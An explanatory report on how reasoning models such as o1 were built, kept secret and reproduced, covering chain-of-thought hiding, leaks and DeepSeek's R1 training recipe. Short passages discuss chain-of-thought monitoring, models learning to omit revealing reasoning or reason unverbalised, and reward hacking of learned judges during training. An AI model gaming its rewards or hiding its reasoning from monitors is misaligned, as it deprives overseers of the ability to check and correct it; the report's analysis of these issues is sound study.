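# Keeping reasoning models secret: how AI training methods get out, and why companies publish or withhold them

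## What a reasoning model is and what its maker can keep secret

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps at length before answering. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek have since released their own. Most of these companies sell access to their models but keep secret both their training methods and the text the models write before the final answer.

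A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which token, a short word or part of a longer one, is likely to come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again to build up a reply. Its choices depend on its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model can have a trillion weights, and training adjusts them. Developers first train the model on a huge body of existing text, after which it can continue almost any passage plausibly. It learns to work through problems mostly in a later stage of training.

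Take a small question that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses as an example for developers: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? A model that answers at once has a single pass in which to get it right. A reasoning model first writes something like this (the text is invented, but the manner is typical):

> I need the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The digits of 1071 add up to 9, so 3 divides it. The digits of 462 add up to 12, so 3 divides it too. That leaves 357 and 154. Both divide by 7, giving 51 and 22, which share no factors. So the answer is 3 × 7 = 21. I'll check it another way. 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147. Then 462 − 3 × 147 = 31. Hmm, that doesn't fit. 3 × 147 is 441, so it's 21, not 31. And 147 is 7 × 21, so the answer is 21.

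The intermediate steps are the model's chain of thought, and the text of one such chain is a reasoning trace. Each new token depends on everything already written, so the model can correct a wrong step before it answers, as the slip near the end shows. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, describes a model that had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing.

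A model can learn to produce such traces through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without handwritten examples to imitate. The model attempts the same problem many times, say sixteen, and a short program compares each final answer with the known one, 21. Attempts that end in 21 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in the successful attempts more likely. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result a second way, become more common. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer, not the steps.

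The approach suits problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. One of o1's researchers gave the example of Sudoku in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital: solving a puzzle may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in early 2025 that companies had so far applied the idea mostly to mathematics and programming. He credited OpenAI with doing this first.

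The gains were large enough to give OpenAI a reason to keep its method secret. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the improvement to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that trained the model's chain of thought, but did not explain how the algorithm rewarded the model's attempts.

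### Five kinds of secret

The method behind a model like o1 consists of several things, which leak in different ways. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists four properties that determine how hard know-how is to protect: how big it is, how many people need it for their work, where it resides, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. The study leaves out weights and raw datasets, but the same properties also help in judging how hard those are to protect.

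| What the company hides | Who sees it by default | What would have to escape |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a method works | Insiders before release, everyone afterwards | One sentence |
| The training recipe | The researchers and engineers who build and run the training | Anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| The data and practice tasks | The staff and suppliers who collect or write them | About 100 megabytes for 100,000 tasks of 1,000 characters each |
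| The weights | Staff with access to the servers that hold them | Nearly the whole file, about a terabyte for a trillion weights at one byte each |
| The reasoning traces | The company alone for most closed models, whoever runs the model for open-weight ones | About 40 kilobytes for a trace of 10,000 tokens, times however many a rival needs |

The sizes in bytes are rough estimates based on about four characters per token, and real models and datasets vary widely. Even so, the items range from one that fits in a text message to one that fills a hard drive.

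The first secret a company loses is that a method works, because releasing the product reveals it. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly uping security following rumored foreign threats* relayed a report that, during o1's development, only pre-approved staff could discuss the model in shared office areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice. When a customer waits a minute, pays for thousands of unseen tokens and gets the solution to a problem that last year's model failed to solve, they learn that the approach works, but not how to reproduce it.

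The training recipe covers the algorithms, data, settings and order of steps that produce the model. It exists as code, as internal documents, and in the memory of the people who wrote it, so securing one copy does little to protect the others. A short trick is harder to protect than a whole training pipeline because one person can memorise it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to put it strongly. But the experts RAND consulted made much the same point about the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. They said its core idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

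The practice tasks get less attention. For a reasoning model, these are problems paired with a way to check the answer, and a good set takes work to assemble. The set is too large to memorize, unlike a short trick, but stealing even part of it is useful, because a tenth of the tasks still works as a training set.

A tenth of a weight file, by contrast, is close to worthless. The weights are a single digital object, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for very large transfers. If they are stolen, the loss is immediate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that whoever holds the file can run the model without doing any research, while a stolen recipe helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. But the recipe can also be used for every later model. A close look at the weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

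Reasoning traces differ from the other four because the company makes a new one every time a customer asks a question. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A single trace gives away one worked solution. The danger to the company is that a rival could collect many traces and use them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data.

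### What users see today

Users of the main closed models get at most a reasoning summary, a shortened account of the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, no setting returns the raw text. A separate model writes the summary, which is off on the newest Claude models unless the developer asks for it. For the divisor question, the guide shows a summary of five short lines containing the steps of Euclid's algorithm and the result. A reader can't tell from those lines whether the original included a false start.

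OpenAI follows a similar policy for its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can see how many reasoning tokens a request used and can ask for a summary, but they cannot read the tokens themselves. Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. All three companies charge for the full hidden text, however short the summary. They can also send developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which developers cannot read but can pass back so that the model can continue from it on a later request.

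Anthropic used to show more of its models' thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells Claude. Customers could still seek the full text from Claude 4 at that point, but they had to contact their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*.

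The developer of an open-weight model can't hide its chain of thought, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also showed the whole chain of thought to users of its own service. The feature was very popular, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an Asimov's Addendum essay arguing for more disclosure, credits it with putting pressure on Western companies to open up. The developer of an open-weight model can still keep the training data and methods secret.

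### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

In the September 2024 announcement, OpenAI gave four reasons for withholding o1's chains of thought but explained only two of them.

The first reason was monitoring. If the chain of thought is legible and reflects what the model is actually doing, the company can "read the mind" of the model and look, for example, for signs that it is manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes freely. Training it to keep its chain of thought polite or within policy could teach it to leave out the revealing parts, so OpenAI said it could not apply such training there. The second reason was that OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, since without that training it may contain things the company does not want the public to see. OpenAI listed the other two reasons, user experience and competitive advantage, without explaining them. It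 acknowledged that hiding the chain of thought had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

Monitoring does not by itself require secrecy, since a company can read its model's chain of thought, refrain from training on it, and let customers read it too. But Asimov's Addendum explains that once the public can see ugly or embarrassing reasoning, the company has an incentive to train it away, and then loses what it wanted to monitor. This is a reasonable argument for filtering what ordinary users see, but a weaker one for refusing the text to a paying developer or an outside safety researcher. Monitoring also depends, as OpenAI said, on the chain of thought being faithful. *Caution*, a 2026 opinion column in Mint, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning without putting it into words. To the extent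 that models work this way, a monitor can catch less from the trace, and a rival can probably copy less.

On the day OpenAI released o1, the programmer Simon Willison discussed its decision to hide the model's reasoning in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024). He took "competitive advantage", a reason OpenAI gave, to mean that it did not want other companies training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He disliked the policy because he would be paying for tokens he could not inspect and building on a process he could not follow.

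OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, confirmed the point about rivals in a Reddit question-and-answer session in early 2025, soon after R1 came out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) quotes him as saying that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". He added that people, or at least power users, wanted to see it, and that OpenAI would look for a balance. OpenAI settled on a fuller summary for its o3-mini model, with a processing step that removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, a company representative gave the user-experience reason again, saying the raw text stayed hidden because it was hard to understand.

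OpenAI's open-weight models, called gpt-oss, offer a partial check on these explanations, because they give the raw chain of thought to any developer who runs them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells those developers not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. OpenAI therefore lets developers see unfiltered reasoning from gpt-oss but not from o1's successors. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody can withhold a trace from the person whose machine generates it. Still, concern about content explains only why end users get a summary. Concern about distillation explains why developers who pay for o1's successors also get no more than a summary.

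These reasons cover one kind of secret at one company. We can ask the same two questions about all five kinds and about every company that trains reasoning models: how hard is the secret to keep, and when does the company want to keep it?

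## How long OpenAI kept its reasoning method to itself before release

OpenAI's researchers were confident in their reasoning method by about November 2023, and the company released the first model built with it in September 2024. The project's existence leaked within weeks, and during those ten months reporters learned its code names, its purpose and a rough outline of how it worked. The training recipe did not leak, and outsiders had no good idea of how large the improvement was. No rival released a comparable model in that time.

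### From Q* to o1

OpenAI began working on reasoning well before it had much to keep secret. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company was starting to experiment in 2020 with giving models more computation when they answer, and that it "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, puts the turning point in October or November 2023. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says the team saw "signs of life", tried more things and gradually saw better signs, until he was convinced that this would be a big deal. Few people needed to know the details at first, when the reasoning team was small. It grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold,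 OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Ashvin Nair.

The first leak came almost at once, on 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023) linked the episode to a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). It cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. One of the two said that the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. The Verge soon reported a denial that the board had received any such letter.

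The timing fits Brown's account. The day before his dismissal, Altman said at a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room "in the last couple weeks" for one of the four great advances in OpenAI's history. But a competitor could do little with the report. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, already solved most grade-school word problems, so the one concrete fact about Q* did not sound like a breakthrough. The name also misled outsiders, who guessed that Q* combined Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning technique, with A*, an algorithm for searching through possible paths. Rivals later matched o1 without any such search.

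Much better information came out in mid-July 2024, when Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Reporters had seen an internal document that described OpenAI's goals for the project, such as models that could plan ahead and do research on the web by themselves, but not how it would achieve them. A source called Strawberry's workings "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". Other sources still revealed some details. One said that Strawberry was a special form of post-training, the stage in which a developer adapts a model already trained on a huge body of text, and that it resembled a Stanford method published in 2022 called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner).

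That was a useful clue, because the STaR paper was public and its method is closely related to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In STaR, a model writes out reasoning for many problems, the researchers keep mainly the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again.

OpenAI also dropped hints itself. Two people told Reuters that they had seen demonstrations earlier in 2024 in which Q* answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could handle. Four more had heard the company tell developers and other outsiders that it was close to releasing much better reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) was more sceptical. It noted that in the eight months since the Q* rumours OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which combined text and images in new ways, but that human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon".

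OpenAI restricted discussion of o1 in shared areas of its offices as part of a practice it called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. Employees needed specific clearance for each project. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes someone familiar with the policy, who told the same newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing." Some staff found it almost impossible to work that way, and OpenAI later refined the system. The rules may well have protected the training method, but they did not keep the project's name or purpose secret.

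By late August, Strawberry's purpose was largely public. The Information reported that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to American national security officials over the summer and was using it to develop its next flagship model, code-named Orion. Its sources also said that Strawberry gave better answers when it had extra time to "think", and that researchers hoped to put a smaller version into a chatbot that autumn. Altman had alluded to the name earlier that month by posting a picture of strawberries online.

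OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, and Metz (2024) confirmed in Bloomberg that day that it was the model known internally as Strawberry. Close followers of the press already knew that OpenAI had a post-training method, probably similar to STaR, that made a model better at mathematics and programming by letting it think for longer. But they had not seen its performance measured. Besides the exam results, OpenAI now reported that o1 was the first model to beat experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. People could also try the model.

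### What OpenAI believed about its rivals

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes that he heard about OpenAI's thinking from a credible source, whom he does not name. According to the source, OpenAI's employees believed that the other leading companies had already made similar progress with reinforcement learning and reasoning, when those companies were well behind. OpenAI had kept the improvements to itself for some time, and releasing o1 helped its rivals much more than it had expected. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well, given all the press reports and, presumably, rumours.

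The chronology supports the claim that OpenAI held the method back for a while. Fairly good evidence, some of it from OpenAI's own researchers, also suggests that rivals were behind. Brown told Latent Space about a colleague who left for a competitor after the team had discovered the method but before the release. The colleague had not thought the Strawberry models were especially important. When o1 came out, people at the new company were alarmed, and it "pivoted the whole research agenda" towards reasoning. It would not have needed to if it already had an equivalent method. Brown does not name the company and is repeating what someone else told him, but the story is specific and he was in a position to hear it.

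McGrew gave a similar account, telling Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years before it spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "just in a few months". Both men have some reason to present OpenAI as the pioneer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had no such reason but also credited OpenAI with being first.

DeepSeek, one of OpenAI's rivals, already had a central part of the method before o1 was released. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which it later used to train R1. GRPO rewards each attempt at a problem according to how it compares with the model's other attempts. But DeepSeek had only seen it produce a modest gain. In that first paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a test of competition mathematics from about 47% to 52%.

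When o1 appeared, Google had been working on both longer thinking and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but it did not have a general-purpose model that combined them. In July 2024 its AlphaProof system, which learned by reinforcement learning, solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. However, AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, which is very different from a chatbot reasoning in ordinary English. A month later, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley released a paper on the value of extra computation while a model answers. *o1: Smarter than we think* (2024), a guide to OpenAI's model, quotes the paper's finding that this could let a small model beat one 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success.

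Anthropic's work from this period is harder to judge from the public record. Its founders were at OpenAI during the 2020 experiments that McGrew describes, but he says the serious work on reasoning began after they left.

An OpenAI employee who looked at all this in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that the others were close. They were publishing on related problems, and Reuters had reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and most academic laboratories were experimenting with ways to improve reasoning. The mistake Greenblatt describes is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for it beyond his unnamed source. Neither Brown nor McGrew says in these interviews what OpenAI believed about its competitors.

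*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* is the one other report of the mistaken belief, in an essay by Buck and Anders on Redwood's blog. It dates the secret the same way, counting ten months from the Q* reports to o1, and adds: "I hear that they incorrectly assumed that the other companies knew about this." Greenblatt also works at Redwood, so both accounts may come from one person and shouldn't be treated as independent.

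Greenblatt also did not specify which employees held the belief, and one reader asked him whether he meant Altman and the board. A researcher's mistaken impression of Google affects a release only if the people who approve releases share it or act on it. Those people may have had other reasons. Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, told GZERO Media (2024) that the timing seemed to have more to do with OpenAI's attempt to raise its valuation, reportedly to about $150 billion. The two explanations could both be true, but the attempt to raise the valuation would explain a September release even if OpenAI had judged its lead correctly.

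### Why the rumours were not enough

Another reader asked Greenblatt what rivals had learned from o1's release that they had not already learned from the rumours, since OpenAI never explained how it had trained the model. The reader mentioned an argument by the researcher Jesse Hoogland that OpenAI had still let slip enough to narrow down the possible methods considerably. Greenblatt answered that the few facts in the release had helped a great deal, mostly because people could use the model rather than because of anything in the announcement. He also thought that other companies had not been very motivated to copy the work before then because they were unsure how important it was or how good the results were.

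Suppose, for illustration, that a serious attempt to train a reasoning model would cost a company $50 million in compute, and that success would be worth $300 million. A research manager who has read about Q* and puts the chance of success at 10% expects a return of $30 million, and spends the compute on something else. After the release, the manager knows that the method exists and works. Even if the company's own team has only a 50% chance of reproducing it, the expected return is now $150 million, so the attempt is worth funding even though the manager has learned nothing about the algorithm.

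OpenAI found it hard to commit compute to reasoning even after seeing the results. Brown told Latent Space that compute was scarce in 2023 and that anything spent on reasoning had to come from another project. Staff argued over whether the method would generalise and whether the company was focusing on it too much. The colleague who moved to a competitor knew about the Strawberry models and still underrated them. A manager at another company who had only a news story about grade-school mathematics as evidence had a much weaker case for taking compute away from projects that were already working.

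A small trial might not have settled the matter. Simple ideas in machine learning often take weeks or months to get working, and the team learns very little from a failed attempt, because the cause could be a bad idea or a small mistake in the code. A good idea can also fail because the model is too weak. Brown says that a language model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it, and that the same approach would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A company that had tried the idea early, on a weak model, might have had its own evidence that the rumours were overblown.

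This complicates Greenblatt's conclusion that secrecy worked. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI did keep its method secret. But its lead was probably also protected by competitors' doubts, which it had little control over. The same precautions might preserve a lead for much less time if rivals took the next rumour seriously, as they have more reason to do after o1.

### Whether such secrets can be kept

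Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, seemed to take the opposite view in early 2025. When someone suggested that other companies would soon replicate o1, since Silicon Valley companies often hire each other's staff and may also be spied on, he replied, "Of course. The secrets cannot be kept". He noted that everyone was already claiming to have cloned o1 and that dozens of papers purported to explain it.

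Branwen and Greenblatt are largely talking about different periods. Greenblatt's evidence comes from the ten months before the release, when rivals had only rumours. Branwen made his remark about four months after the release, when anyone could study the product and every competitor knew the method was worth copying. A secret could last most of a year in the first situation and a few months in the second. They disagree only if Branwen's remark also covers unreleased work. In that case o1 is evidence against him, but only because the method stayed secret for ten months, since rumours about it did get out.

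However, Branwen thought DeepSeek might be the only group claiming to have reproduced o1 that had really done so. Its model had learned by itself to stop and backtrack with phrases like "wait a minute". He regarded this as the distinctive sign of the real method and could not recall seeing it in the other models. He added that the need for scale had never been a secret, but that a company still had to do the scaling and pay for it.

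## What the release of o1 gave away and how others rebuilt the method

OpenAI released o1 without publishing its training recipe. A little over four months later, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published recipes for models that roughly matched it, and both recipes were simpler than most outsiders had expected. Competitors learned from the release that the method worked and could rule out many explanations of how it worked, but they still had to find the right one by experiment.

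### What o1 showed without a recipe

OpenAI called its reinforcement learning a "highly data-efficient training process", and a specialist could infer a fair amount from that description. If the reinforcement learning needed little data, OpenAI had probably not paid people to write huge numbers of worked solutions for the model to imitate. And if the model reasoned in a chain of thought, it was probably still an ordinary language model writing one token after another.

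The announcement also included two graphs of o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam, one against the compute used for training and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, the score rose fairly steadily each time the compute multiplied. OpenAI left the amounts off the axes, so nobody could work out how much compute it had used. But rivals now knew that the method kept improving with scale, so they had reason to continue even if their early results were modest.

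The easiest way to spend more compute on a question is to ask the model many times and take the most common answer. GPT-4o scored only 13% on the exam this way, with 64 attempts at each problem, while o1 scored 74% with one attempt, so OpenAI must have changed the model itself. Human evaluators strongly preferred o1-preview, the early version, to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had trained the model on problems with checkable answers.

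OpenAI hid the reasoning in ordinary use, but it published a few sample traces with the announcement. In one, the model tries to break a cipher and keeps starting again with "Alternatively, perhaps". In another, it interrupts its work on a chemistry problem with "Wait" and corrects a formula. These samples were far too few to train on, but they showed competitors what success would look like in their own models' writing. Gwern Branwen used much the same test to judge which supposed o1 clones were real.

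Three OpenAI researchers gave further hints in public when they discussed o1's backtracking and the benefits of longer thinking in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown also said in 2024 that the team had been planning how to get the model to do such things when they found that it was working them out on its own. A competitor could conclude that it did not need to program these behaviors in.

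### Hoogland's four possibilities

A few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, Jesse Hoogland argued in *o1 a technical primer* that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". His reasoning was that o1 was a standard language model that OpenAI had changed late in training, and that such training has few ingredients: chains of thought, a learning algorithm and a verifier. A verifier is anything that estimates whether an answer is right, such as a program that runs tests or a second language model. There are only so many ways to combine these. Drawing on a talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, Hoogland listed four:

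- **Guess and check.** As in STaR, the developer trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts and discards the rest.
- **Process rewards.** A second model, known as a process reward model, scores the reasoning step by step. In the divisor example from the start of this report, it would mark down "3 × 147 = 31" immediately instead of waiting for the final answer.
- **Search.** A program explores several possible next steps, follows the promising ones and trains the model on what it finds. The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go.
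- **Spliced traces.** The developer takes a wrong attempt, inserts a phrase like "wait, that's wrong", adds a correct continuation and trains the model on the result. Branwen had suggested this one.

Hoogland thought splicing was unlikely because it contradicted Brown's remark that the model had picked up these habits by itself. He thought guess and check was probably too wasteful, and that calling it reinforcement learning was a stretch. Rush thought some form of process rewards was the most likely answer. Search was also appealing because it would explain why o1 backtracked, but open research had had little success with it.

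The answer seems to have been closest to guess and check. After R1 came out, Hoogland wrote in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that it pointed to "the simplest possible approach", with no need for process reward models or tree search. R1's main training differs a little from the version on his list, because it also makes failed attempts less likely instead of just discarding them. His original argument holds up in a weaker form. The public facts produced a list short enough for a well-funded company to test every item, but they did not identify the right one. Well-informed people who tried to pick it by reasoning alone mostly picked something more complicated.

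### Why the guesses went wrong

The simple method was already public, but its early results had not looked very impressive. DeepSeek's first results with GRPO had been modest. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published a version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in its Tülu 3 models in November 2024. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that his team normally trained for hundreds of steps, and trained its biggest models for only about 50. DeepSeek later trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps.

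Some of OpenAI's figures probably misled people about how o1 was trained. The highest AIME score in the announcement, 93%, came from generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a "learned scoring function". OpenAI used a similar function to choose which programs to submit in a test on a programming olympiad. A reader could easily have concluded that a function like this was also central to the training.

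Distrust of OpenAI may also have played a part. One commenter on *o1 a technical primer* described almost exactly the right setup, with rewards from an automatic check. Hoogland agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation of the announcement, but he doubted it was that simple because OpenAI had not committed to straightforward interpretations. Another commenter had guessed from o1's uneven scores that its training relied mostly on automatic checks.

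DeepSeek tried both of the more elaborate ideas and gave them up. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe the failures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper they released with the model and later expanded. Process rewards were hard to use because a single step in general reasoning is difficult to define, and judging automatically whether that step is correct is even harder. The model also learned to exploit flaws in the judge, which is called reward hacking.

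Tree search failed for other reasons. A chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every point, so the number of branches grows far faster. DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to estimate which partial answers were promising, which DeepSeek found very hard to train. The team warns that its failures don't prove that either approach is hopeless. Companies rarely publish such failures, which are still useful to competitors.

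### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. R1-Zero was close to a pure experiment in reinforcement learning, and R1 was meant for users. Nature published a peer-reviewed account of both in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Each training problem came with a short instruction to write out the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning. At each step of training, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each, and a program scored all 512 attempts with two rewards:

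- **Accuracy.** Is the final answer correct? For programming problems, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests.
- **Format.** Did the model put its reasoning inside the tags?

The two rewards had equal weight. DeepSeek left out learned judges at this stage because it had seen models game them in long training runs.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, then turned the rewards into changes to the weights. If the rewards for the attempts at one problem are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then attempt $i$ gets an "advantage" of

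$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the rewards, leaving aside the format reward, are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six incorrect ones somewhat less likely.

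If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, which is one reason a good set of practice tasks is valuable.

The full objective adds two safeguards. For each attempt $o_i$ at a question $q$, let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the updated model would write that text, divided by the probability under the model that actually wrote it. GRPO adjusts the weights to maximise

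$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

averaged over many questions. The "clip" removes the incentive to change the probability of a text too far in one update. The last term, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek made the penalty small (0.001) and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the whole run.

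PPO, the older standard algorithm, makes the comparison by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the first model may reverse itself thousands of tokens later. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. So GRPO saved DeepSeek money and effort, but it was probably not essential. Lambert likewise thought that the rewards and the data were the key, and that many details of the algorithm were interchangeable.

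Over the 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. (DeepSeek's first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave 71%.) A majority vote over many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any reward for length, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

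DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often while rethinking its work. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, and it says this caused a jump in both length and performance. The base model's training data also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have found and strengthened behavior that the model could already produce occasionally.

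This would explain why the same method failed on weaker models. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As the models' answers grew longer, they became repetitive. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same trace and was weak at writing and following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

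R1's training began with a few thousand readable examples. To make them, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more the same way, and had people check the results. R1 therefore tends to use "I" in its reasoning, where R1-Zero used "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek chose this style to please users but admits that it may lead them to trust the model too much.

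DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, much as it had for R1-Zero, and added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

The next stage was guess and check in Hoogland's sense. DeepSeek used that model to write solutions to many problems and kept only the correct ones, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and answering factual questions. It then started again from the base model and trained it on the combined set.

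The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which mixed checkable problems with general requests. A program can't check whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so here DeepSeek used learned judges, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When it trained with them for longer, the judges' scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, likewise explains that reasoning skills are fragile at first and that a learned judge is safe to use only once they are well established.

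| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | A few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
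| R1 after stage 3 | About 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on mixed requests | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

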